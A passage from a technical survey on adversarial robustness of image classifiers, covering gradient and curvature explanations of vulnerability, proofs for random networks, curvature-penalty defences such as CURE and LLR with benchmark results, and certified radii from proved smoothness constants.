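In another experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the image size and architecture fixed and trained networks with different methods, including gradient penalties, single-step attacks and PGD, each at several strengths. They then attacked every network with PGD and plotted its vulnerability against its average gradient norm. The networks fell close to a single curve regardless of training method. This is good evidence that the gradient norm tracks vulnerability across methods, at least at the budget they used.

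The attack could change each colour value by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 of the 255 steps, compared with eight steps for the usual CIFAR-10 budget. With β fixed, the ratio of the largest possible remainder to the linear gain would be about six times as high at eight steps as at 1.3. The experiment with enlarged images used an even smaller budget of 0.08%, or a fifth of one step.

### What a large gradient proves

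The lower half of the two-sided bound turns the linear explanation into a proof, provided that the gradient doesn't change much nearby. To prove that a decision flips, it helps to apply the bound to the network's score instead of its loss. Let F(x) be the score of a two-class network, which chooses one class when F is positive and the other when F is negative. Suppose F(x) is positive, and let β be the smoothness constant of F. A step of length r in the best linear direction lowers the score by at least

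r‖∇F(x)‖∗ − βr²/2.

The decision flips once this exceeds F(x). Some r achieves this whenever

‖∇F(x)‖∗² > 2βF(x),

and a perturbation of size 2F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖∗ is then always enough. That is at most twice the distance a purely linear score would require.

For example, suppose the score is 1 and its gradient has a dual norm of 4. If the score were linear, a perturbation of size 0.25 would bring it to zero. With β = 6, the guaranteed distance is 1/3. With β = 8 or more, the guarantee disappears, because the slope may flatten out before the score changes sign. A large gradient therefore guarantees a small harmful perturbation only when β is small enough.

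### Adversarial examples in random networks

Checking this condition requires the sizes of the score, the gradient and the curvature, which probability theory can supply for a network with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and an input of length √d. With high probability, its score is at most of order 1 and its gradient has a length of order 1. The norm of its Hessian is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The left side of the condition therefore stays roughly constant as d grows, while the right side shrinks towards zero. A single gradient step of roughly constant length flips the decision, and this length is about 1/√d of the input's length. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that would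 be about 1.8%, ignoring constants. Bubeck and colleagues present this as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation.

ReLU networks need a different argument because they have no finite β. Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient directly. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction ρ of its length during the step, the step achieves at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the predicted change in the score. The gradient of a wide random ReLU network jumps at every kink, but each hidden unit contributes only a small part of the gradient, so a step of constant length can cross many kinks without changing it much.

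*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the linear explanation is false because the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of the network's linear regions, significantly more than a path in a random direction. This finding rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which both images lie in the same linear region. But counting the boundaries doesn't measure how much the gradient changes at each one, and the size of the remainder depends on that change.

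Proofs for random networks have become more general. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the first such result, by Daniely and Shacham in 2020, covered ReLU networks whose layers get narrower with depth and used many small gradient steps. Bubeck and colleagues needed only one step and allowed much wider hidden layers, though the width still had to be less than exponential in d. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri then extended the one-step result to ReLU networks with many layers, again with a limit on width.

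Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that limit. Earlier proofs showed that the score is nearly linear throughout a ball around the input, but Montanari and Wu proved this only along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses. Their result covers a broad class of activation functions, including some with kinks, so near-linearity doesn't depend on each unit being smooth.

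Those results all concern fully connected networks. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, treated convolutional networks with a geometric argument that doesn't use the gradient. In the simplest case, the network's activation functions are odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). Half of all rotations of the input then give a positive score, and the other half give a negative score. In high dimensions, any set containing half of the rotations is close to almost all the others, so an input whose score has the opposite sign is nearly always close by. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that input. Montanari and Wu make the same point about older geometric arguments, which explain why adversarial examples are common but not why a simple gradient step finds them.

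### The 2026 theorem on convolutional networks

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) applies the gradient argument to convolutional networks. If an input with all N coordinates between −1 and 1 is fixed and the network's weights are then drawn at random, one gradient step of bounded ℓ2 length flips the sign of the score with probability at least 0.95. The bound on the length depends on the network's depth and activation function but not on N.

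If most coordinates are well away from zero, the input has length of order √N, so the perturbation is smaller than the input by a factor of order √N. This is essentially the best possible rate, because changing the output of even a random linear classifier takes a perturbation of that order.

The proof finds constants a and C for which three statements hold with high probability:

- The score F(x) is at most a in absolute value.
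- The gradient of F at x has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

Suppose the score is positive, and take a step of length 2a/‖∇F(x)‖ against the gradient. That length is at most 2a/C, so the step stays inside the ball. If the gradient were constant, the score would fall by 2a. The slope along the step stays at least two-thirds as steep as it was at the start, so the score falls by at least 4a/3. It started no higher than a, so it ends at −a/3 or below.

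Limiting the change in the gradient takes the most work. Daniely and Mehalel bound it by a product of factors that depend on the largest component of the gradient at any layer, the most that a convolution can stretch its input, and the change in the slopes of the activation functions. The last two stay bounded as the image grows, while the largest gradient component shrinks towards zero because the gradient is spread over more components. The length of the gradient doesn't shrink with it, so for large enough images the gradient is almost constant across the ball.

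The theorem assumes Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and widths that don't increase too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of pixel positions, and an ordinary colour image has three channels.

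The theorem's constants are too loose for networks of practical size. One term in the failure probability is 2Pt·e^(−0.005c), where P is the number of positions, t the number of layers and c the smallest number of channels. With 32 × 32 positions and a single layer, this term falls below 1% only when c exceeds about 2,400. Proofs of this kind are rarely optimized for tight constants, so real networks may behave this way at much smaller sizes, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

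It also describes networks before training, and training can change both the gradient and the curvature. Together with the earlier results, it strongly supports the view that most architectures start out vulnerable.

### Why a small gradient is not enough

All these proofs start from a large gradient and show that the network is vulnerable. A defender needs the opposite result, that a network with a small gradient is safe, and the two-sided bound gives this only if β is small too. Compare the earlier example, here called network A, with a network B that has a smaller gradient but a larger β. Both have a clean loss of 0.3 and face a budget of 0.1:

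| | Gradient norm ‖g‖∗ | Smoothness constant β | First-order estimate | Range for the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.30 to 1.35 |

Network B's gradient at the clean input is a quarter the size of A's, and its first-order estimate is lower, yet its worst-case loss could be more than twice as high. This is because B's gradient may be very different a short distance from the clean input.

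Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found signs of this in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, the gradient norm at a test image was on average only half as large as in its surroundings. The first-order estimate therefore missed about half of the damage, even though the attack changed each colour value by no more than a fifth of a step. They suggest that this may be why training with multi-step attacks works better in practice than with single-step ones.

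The remainder can be as large as the linear gain only if β is at least 2‖g‖∗/ε. At a budget of ε = 0.0008, that is 2,500 times the gradient norm. If the same β applied at a budget of 8/255, the bound would allow a remainder about 39 times the linear gain. The actual remainder could be much smaller, but we can't establish that from the gradient alone.

Supporters of the gradient view can fairly reply that the gradient norm still tracked the damage throughout training. A measure that is consistently too low by a factor of two can still rank networks correctly. This holds as long as the gradient at the data points rises and falls with the gradient around them, as it did for the training methods in these experiments but does not under gradient masking.

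## The view that curvature deserves as much control as the gradient

A small gradient at the clean input is not enough to keep the worst-case loss low, so some researchers want training to limit both the linear gain and the remainder. Their case began with a measurement showing that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved, even though its objective contains no curvature term.

### What adversarial training does to the curvature

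In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) started with ordinary image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They fine-tuned each one on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from a trained network let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

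They then estimated the eigenvalues of the input Hessian H at 100 random test images. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 eigenvalues. In the original networks a few were large and the rest were small, and fine-tuning shrank the large ones drastically.

The estimate relies on products of H and a direction z, each of which takes two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately kept the step h well above zero. The class scores of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives almost everywhere, so an exact Hessian does not capture the jumps in slope at the kinks. A finite step crosses some of those kinks and measures the change in slope, which matters more to an attacker than the curvature at a single point.

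The flattening also shows up in how the networks respond to attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step does far more damage than one that uses only the gradient at the clean image. On the fine-tuned network, a 20-step attack gains only about four percentage points over a one-step attack. A small remainder would produce this result, because a single gradient step is the best attack on a linear loss.

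Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrast their result with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a small perturbation does great harm under a linear loss only if that loss is steep. Adversarial training seems to move networks towards a loss that is linear and nearly flat.

### How curvature shortens the distance to a mistake

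To connect curvature with robustness, the same paper approximates the loss near x by the quadratic ℓ(x) + ⟨g, r⟩ + rᵀHr/2 and considers the shortest perturbation r, in the ℓ2 norm, that raises this quadratic to a threshold t. With two classes, t is 0.693, the loss at which the correct class has probability one half. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the increase in loss the attacker needs, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive.

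A perturbation of length α raises the quadratic by at most α‖g‖₂ + να²/2. The attacker needs this to reach c, and solving for α shows that no successful perturbation is shorter than

(√(‖g‖₂² + 2νc) − ‖g‖₂) / ν.

Moving along u, the unit eigenvector for ν, gives an upper bound on the perturbation length the attacker needs. The slope in that direction is a = |⟨g, u⟩|, so the bound is the same formula with a in place of ‖g‖₂. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u.

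Networks A and B from the comparison of gradient norms both have a clean loss of 0.3, so c = 0.393. Suppose that their gradient norms of 2 and 0.5 are ℓ2 norms and that ν equals their smoothness constants of 10 and 200. If the loss were linear, the threshold would be at a distance of 0.197 for A and 0.786 for B, so B would look four times as robust. In the quadratic model, A's distance is between 0.144 and 0.280, depending on the angle between g and u, while B's is between 0.060 and 0.063. B's gradient hardly affects this distance. Even if training reduced the gradient to zero, a perturbation of length 0.063 would still reach the threshold, because a length of √(2c/ν) is always enough.

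The lower limit comes from replacing β with ν in the upper end of the two-sided bound, setting the result equal to t, and solving for the budget. But ν describes the curvature only at x, so the theorem applies to the quadratic, not the network.

On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between g and u averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. Two random directions in that space would give about 0.02. The gradient therefore points roughly in the direction where the loss curves most, which makes the two limits fairly close. This alignment also suggested a way to penalise curvature with little computation.

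### Penalising the change in the gradient

Adversarial training reduces curvature, but the reduction could be a side effect of whatever makes the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by reducing the curvature directly, without training on perturbed images. They called the method CURE, for curvature regularisation.

A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. It equals the average of ‖Hz‖₂² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, but a good estimate takes many vectors, and each one costs a gradient computation. CURE uses a single direction instead, z = sign(g) scaled to length 1, and adds to the training loss a multiple of

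‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂².

This is the square of the left side of the smoothness condition, for one pair of points and in the ℓ2 norm. A small value for one pair doesn't guarantee a small value for others, so the penalty doesn't give a valid β. However, the researchers separately estimated the sum over all directions, and it also fell during training.

FGSM training and CURE both step from x along the sign of the gradient, so they use nearly the same point. FGSM training lowers the loss at that point, which can be done by bending the loss surface around it, whereas CURE makes the gradient there match the gradient at x.

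Twenty epochs of fine-tuning gave the following results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 20 steps of PGD:

| Network | Images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet | Attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. Going from 0% to about 40% without training on the loss at an attacked image is strong evidence that curvature is a cause of vulnerability and not just a symptom. The paper calls the result comparable to adversarial training, which is generous, since CURE trails by four to seven points. It suggests that the shortfall may come from effects beyond second order or from poorly tuned settings.

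The WideResNet kept 41.1% accuracy under a hundred steps of PGD and 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't explain much of the gain. Accuracy was somewhat lower in later tests on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The CURE entry, whose clean accuracy matches the WideResNet's, scored 38.5% in these tests, compared with 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

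CURE also needed little compute for its time. Its penalty takes two backward passes per step, compared with roughly ten for adversarial training with a strong attack. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), a study of how stable explanations of a network's decisions are, found that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower than normal.

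### Penalising the remainder itself

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, dropped the Hessian and worked with the remainder directly. Their local linearity measure is the largest error the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bound that motivates it takes one line. The change in the loss is ⟨g, δ⟩ + R(δ), so by the triangle inequality

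|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |⟨g, δ⟩| + |R(δ)| ≤ |⟨g, δ⟩| + γ.

Taking the maximum over δ gives M(ε) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + γ. As before, evaluating the loss at the perturbation that maximizes the linear term gives the lower bound, M(ε) ≥ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ − γ. The worst-case loss therefore lies within γ of the first-order estimate.

How does γ compare with the smoothness bound? If the loss has smoothness constant β within the ball, then |R(δ)| ≤ βε²/2 for every allowed δ, and γ is the largest of these remainders, so

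γ ≤ βε²/2.

For the logistic classifier with a margin of 2 and ‖w‖∗ = 5, the smoothness constant of 6.25 bounds the remainder by 0.031 at ε = 0.1, about twice the γ of 0.015. Adding γ to the first-order estimate gives 0.201, the exact worst-case loss. γ also applies to losses with kinks, which have no finite β, because it requires a gradient only at the clean input.

Qin and colleagues first used γ to examine adversarial training. They trained five WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, generated by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD respectively. With one or two steps, γ was of order 10. A ten-class network that guesses evenly has a loss of only 2.3, so an error of order 10 makes the linear prediction of the loss useless. With four or more steps, γ was of order 0.1. Robustness changed at the same point. Under a strong attack, the first two networks had 0% accuracy and the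 other three had about 46%. The first two had learned to defeat short attacks by making the loss more curved, which is the form of gradient masking that γ detects.

### The training objective and its results

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises the average over the training data of

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|⟨g, δ′⟩|,

where δ′ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction fails worst, and λ and μ are weights that the researchers tuned for each dataset. The last two terms mirror the two terms of the bound. The match isn't exact, since the perturbation with the largest remainder need not be the one with the largest linear gain, and |⟨g, δ′⟩| can therefore be well below ε‖g‖∗.

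This matters less than it might, because a small γ already limits the gradient. A cross-entropy loss is never negative. Choose the perturbation that points straight downhill, so that ⟨g, δ⟩ = −ε‖g‖∗. The loss there is at least zero and at most ℓ(x) − ε‖g‖∗ + γ, which means that ε‖g‖∗ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ. Putting this into the upper bound gives

M(ε) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ.

A network with a low clean loss and a small γ at some input is therefore robust at that input, whatever its gradient. Qin and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument based on a quadratic approximation of the loss. Their experiments partly support this conclusion. With μ set to zero, accuracy under their strongest attack fell only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, but it fell from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

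For CIFAR-10 that attack took each wrong class in turn as a target and ran 200 steps from 20 random starting points. Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same architecture, with softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), as a smooth replacement for ReLU:

| Training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 85.3% | 49.8% |
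| CURE | 84.5% | 45.5% |

TRADES, the best existing defence, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Its published network, which had a different architecture, scored 52.6% under the same attack, 0.2 points below LLR. RobustBench later measured 52.84% for the LLR network, almost exactly the figure in the paper and a closer match than most defences from those years achieved.

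The ImageNet result was more striking. With perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, even though LLR used two attack steps per training image instead of 30. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The attack here was untargeted because trying all 1,000 classes as targets would have taken days. The test covered 1,000 images.

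At 16/255, LLR lost its advantage. It scored 6.1% against 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy dropped to 51.2%. For the same β, a perturbation budget four times as large permits a remainder 16 times as large, so keeping the loss nearly linear over the whole ball is much harder. Qin and colleagues also doubt that the task makes sense with perturbations that large, since their attacks could erase objects from the picture.

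### When the search for γ falls short

Finding γ exactly requires maximising over the same ball as finding M(ε), and is no easier in general. Qin and colleagues estimate γ by gradient search, using 50 steps to measure it and 2 to 15 steps during training. The search returns the remainder at one perturbation, so it can underestimate γ but never overestimate it.

A search can underestimate γ, which makes the upper bound too low. For network B at a budget of 0.1, the first-order estimate is 0.35 and γ could be anything up to 1.0. If a search finds a γ of 0.2, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.55, but if the true γ is 1.0, the actual loss could be as high as 1.35. A proven smoothness constant avoids this problem, though it is usually much larger than necessary.

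Training with very short searches shows both how much a weak search can achieve and where it fails:

| Attack steps in training | Adversarial training | LLR, with μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 44.5% |

With two steps, LLR produced a robust network and adversarial training did not. A plausible explanation is that the LLR penalty makes the loss more nearly linear with each update, so the next short search comes closer to the true maximum. Adversarial training with a weak attack would have the opposite effect, because bending the loss is an easy way to make the attack fail. With a single step, LLR failed too. The network kept 93% accuracy on clean images and almost none under attack, so its true γ must have been large at most inputs despite the penalty.

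Later work has tried to reduce the computation such penalties require. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) introduces a penalty for single-step training, where the main concern is sudden collapse. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) proposes a measure of how quickly successive input derivatives grow and a penalty based on it, but tests them only on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy problem.

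### Expanding the loss in the logits

Both CURE and LLR have to estimate the curvature of a whole network. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee) avoids this by expanding only the last stage, the cross-entropy loss as a function of the logits. The logits are the raw class scores that the softmax function converts to probabilities.

Write f(x) for the vector of logits, p for the resulting probabilities, and y for the vector with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y. Its Hessian has pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ off it. The absolute values in row j add up to

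pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ≤ 1/2,

because the off-diagonal probabilities sum to 1 − pⱼ. For a symmetric matrix, the ℓ2 norm never exceeds the largest such row sum, so the norm of this Hessian is at most 1/2. No smaller constant would do. With two classes at 50% each, the norm is exactly 1/2.

The argument that gave the upper end of the two-sided bound now applies with the logits as the variable. If Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) is the change in the logits, then

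ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ⟨p − y, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖₂²/4.

You and Lee train on the right-hand side instead of the loss at x + δ. Its first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second is approximately ⟨g, δ⟩ for small perturbations, so it resembles the linear gain. The third penalises any change in the logits.

The constant holds for every network, ReLU or not, and does not have to be estimated. All the difficulty is now in computing Δ, which requires running the network at x + δ. That run already gives ℓ(x + δ) exactly, so the bound is useless as an estimate of the loss. It does serve as a training objective, because it also penalises changes that do not affect the loss at this perturbation, such as an equal shift in all the logits.

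The bound also covers only one perturbation. For the logistic classifier, written with two logits of 1 and −1, the worst perturbation at ε = 0.5 changes the logits to −0.25 and 0.25. The three terms are then 0.127, 0.298 and 0.781, and their sum of 1.206 is above the true worst-case loss of 0.974. If a weak attack goes only half as far in the same direction, the bound is 0.471. That is correct for the weaker perturbation, where the loss is 0.387, but it is less than half of the true maximum. A bound on M(ε) would need the largest value of the right-hand side over all allowed perturbations, and finding that value is again a hard search.

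### How much the logit bound helps

You and Lee added their loss to nine existing training methods on CIFAR-10, keeping each method's way of generating perturbations. A selection of their results for ResNet-18 at 8/255, before and after the change, shows the range:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT, which tries several step sizes | 90.0% → 87.6% | 37.2% → 41.5% |
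| N-FGSM, which adds strong noise first | 81.2% → 80.8% | 45.2% → 47.0% |
| ELLE-A, a newer local linearity penalty | 82.1% → 77.6% | 43.5% → 45.5% |
| PGD with 10 steps | 81.5% → 80.2% | 48.3% → 49.9% |
| FGSM-RS, which starts at a random point | 84.3% → 71.1% | 43.3% → 38.5% |

Most methods gained one to four points of robustness and lost some clean accuracy. Two of the better single-step methods, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP, improved against PGD but barely at all against AutoAttack. FGSM-RS got much worse. You and Lee attribute this to its poor perturbations, arguing that smoothing the loss around points an attacker would never choose does little good.

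A second version starts with the new loss and gradually shifts to the ordinary one. With PGD training, it raised both robustness, to 49.0%, and clean accuracy, to 82.8%, so the trade-off between them is not inevitable. PGD training took 2.64 hours instead of 2.34, a modest increase.

These differences are small compared with the noise in the experiments. Plain N-FGSM scores 45.2% under AutoAttack in one of the paper's tables and 49.0% in another, with the same dataset, architecture and budget. That 3.8-point gap is about twice the gain from the new loss. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, since N-FGSM improved in both comparisons and PGD training improved at every budget tested.

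The gains also shrink as the budget grows. For PGD training they were 2.1 points at 4/255, 1.7 at 8/255, 1.4 at 12/255 and 0.7 at 16/255. You and Lee expected this, because the gap between the bound and the loss widens as the logits move further. They also measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian on 1,000 test images, which was generally smaller in networks trained with the bound. So a penalty on the logits also reduces curvature in the input, though the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

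### Where these methods stand now

CURE and LLR are no longer leading defences. In a copy of RobustBench from April 2026, LLR ranks 69th and CURE 87th of 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the average robust accuracy of the 98 at 53.4%, slightly above LLR's 52.8%. The top entry reaches 73.7% through adversarial training of a much larger network with 300 million additional synthetic images. Every figure on the leaderboard depends on an attack's search for the maximum loss, and a stronger attack reduced another entry's measured accuracy from 75.3% to 73.1%.

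Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen similarly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists two large networks with 62.3% and 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with LLR's 47.0% in 2019 under a different attack and on different images. Both networks were adversarially trained with only three PGD steps. LLR's fivefold speed advantage was over training with 30 steps, so much of the practical argument for LLR has gone. In the same list, a ResNet-101 with a shorter training schedule scores 42.2%, which suggests that architecture and training recipe account for a large part of the progress. These results don't show how a modern network would perform with an LLR penalty and the same data.

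The idea of controlling curvature has outlasted the particular methods, but recent evidence suggests that less curvature isn't always better. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends and trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robustness was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. It declined above that range, as the curvature view would predict, but also below it, because a network built from nearly linear units can't represent the task well enough. The softplus function that Qin and colleagues used has a maximum second derivative of 0.25, well below that range.

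Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and measured the Hessian with respect to the weights, not the input, so their results don't show how much input curvature is best. They do show that smoothness competes with the network's ability to fit the data. When training penalizes the remainder, the penalty's weight λ has to be chosen to balance the two.

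## The view that only a proved smoothness constant gives a guarantee

Penalties such as CURE and LLR flatten the loss, but the evidence that they work comes from tests against known attacks, and a stronger attack may be found later. Some researchers therefore want a smoothness constant that is proved to hold throughout the ball. With a proved β, the upper end of the two-sided bound covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that no attack has found. Attacks have pushed losses above bounds that relied on an estimated β.

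### From an upper bound to a certified radius

Suppose the classifier's decision is safe as long as the loss stays below a threshold ℓ₀, and let c = ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) be the room left at the clean input. A perturbation of size r raises the loss by at most r‖g‖∗ + βr²/2. The decision cannot change while this is less than c, and solving the quadratic for r gives the certified radius:

r = (√(‖g‖∗² + 2βc) − ‖g‖∗) / β.

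This is the lower limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived for a quadratic approximation of the loss, except that β replaces ν. Because β holds across the whole ball, the formula now gives a guarantee about the network itself.

When β is close to zero, the radius approaches c/‖g‖∗, the distance at which a linear loss would reach the threshold. When the gradient is zero, the radius is √(2c/β). In general, the radius never falls faster than 1/√β as β grows, so a constant four times too large reduces the radius by at most half, and one a hundred times too large reduces it by at most nine tenths.

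For cross-entropy, the natural threshold is ℓ₀ = ln 2 = 0.693, below which the correct class always has more than half of the probability. The logistic classifier with a margin of 2 and ‖w‖∗ = 5 has a clean loss of 0.127, ‖g‖∗ = 0.596 and β = 6.25, so c = 0.566. Four ways of calculating the distance to a wrong decision give very different answers:

| Method | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
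| Lipschitz constant of the loss | 0.566 / 5 | 0.11 |
| Quadratic bound | formula above | 0.34 |
| True distance | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
| Linear estimate | 0.566 / 0.596 | 0.95 |

The Lipschitz constant gives a valid but poor guarantee because using it means assuming that the loss climbs at its steepest possible rate from the start. The quadratic bound starts from the actual slope and allows it to steepen, and it guarantees 85% of the true distance. The linear estimate is not a guarantee, since it is more than twice the true distance.

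*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* proves when the quadratic bound certifies at least as large a radius as the Lipschitz constant does. If Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the condition for two classes simplifies to

β ≤ 2Λ(Λ − ‖g‖∗)/c.

For the logistic classifier, the right side is about 78, far above the actual value of 6.25. If the loss is increasing at nearly its maximum rate at x, the right side is near zero and the quadratic bound has no advantage.

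### Why a margin is often better than cross-entropy

A cross-entropy threshold of ln 2 is stricter than necessary when there are more than two classes. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.067, the loss is 0.916. This is above ln 2, so the formula cannot certify the prediction, even though the correct class is about six times as likely as any other.

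The alternative is to apply the bound to the correct class's logit minus a rival's. The decision holds while this difference stays positive, so c is its value at the clean input. In the ten-class example, c is ln 6 = 1.79 for every rival. The paper on compositional bounds calculates a radius for each wrong class this way and certifies the smallest.

Bounding the margin rather than the loss also keeps the certified radius from shrinking when larger weights make the classifier more confident. Multiplying all the weights of the logistic classifier by ten raises the margin to 20 and ‖w‖∗ to 50, but the decision boundary does not move and the true distance is still 0.40. The clean loss and its gradient are now almost zero, but β has grown to 625, and the radius certified from the loss drops from 0.34 to 0.047. The radius certified from the margin stays the same, because the margin, its gradient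 and its smoothness constant all grow by the same factor. Since the margin here is linear, that radius is exactly 0.40.

### Where a network's curvature comes from

To prove a value for β one has to trace the curvature back to the network's weights. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input coordinates. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

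H = JᵀSJ + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)∇²fⱼ,

where S is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits and ∇²fⱼ is the Hessian of the j-th logit with respect to the input. The first part comes from the softmax and would be there even if the logits were linear. The second comes from the curvature of the logits themselves.

Under ℓ2, let L be the Lipschitz constant of the logits and K that of their Jacobian. The norm of J is at most L and that of S at most 1/2, so the first part contributes at most L²/2. The vector p − y is never longer than √2, a length it approaches when the network puts all its confidence in one wrong class. The second part therefore contributes at most √2·K, and

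β ≤ L²/2 + √2·K.

The logistic classifier can be used to check the bound. If its two logits are written as m/2 and −m/2, then L = 5/√2 and K = 0, and the bound gives 12.5/2 = 6.25, the constant used above. The formula also accounts for the harm from scaling up the weights, because multiplying the logits by ten multiplies K by ten and L² by a hundred.

### Bounding the constant layer by layer

L and K still have to be found for a deep network. Consider two maps in sequence, an inner map a followed by an outer map b. The Jacobian of the combination is the product of their Jacobians, and moving the input changes both factors. The change in a's Jacobian is at most K_a per unit of distance, and b can amplify it by L_b. The change in b's Jacobian is at most K_b per unit of distance travelled by b's own input, which moves up to L_a times as far as x does, and a's Jacobian multiplies the result by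 up to L_a again. Adding the two gives the composition rule:

K ≤ L_b K_a + K_b L_a².

Applying the rule layer by layer from the input gives a constant for the whole network. The rule also reproduces the bound on β when cross-entropy is the outer map.

The squared term is why K can grow quickly with depth. The tanh activation has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most 0.77. If every tanh layer has a weight matrix of norm 2 whose longest row has length 1, K is 1.54 for one layer, 9.2 for two, 43 for three, and about 3,100 for six. If each matrix had norm 1, K would grow by only 0.77 per layer and reach 4.6 after six. This is why researchers who want provable smoothness often build networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

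In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived what they believed to be the first provable curvature bounds for deep networks. They wrote the Hessian of a logit as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term contains the second derivatives of that layer's activations, multiplied on both sides by the Jacobian of the layers below. Replacing the Jacobians with products of weight norms gives a bound that depends only on the weights, so it can be used as a penalty during training.

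They then used the bound to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary. If F is the difference between two logits, the search minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂²/2 + ηF(x′)

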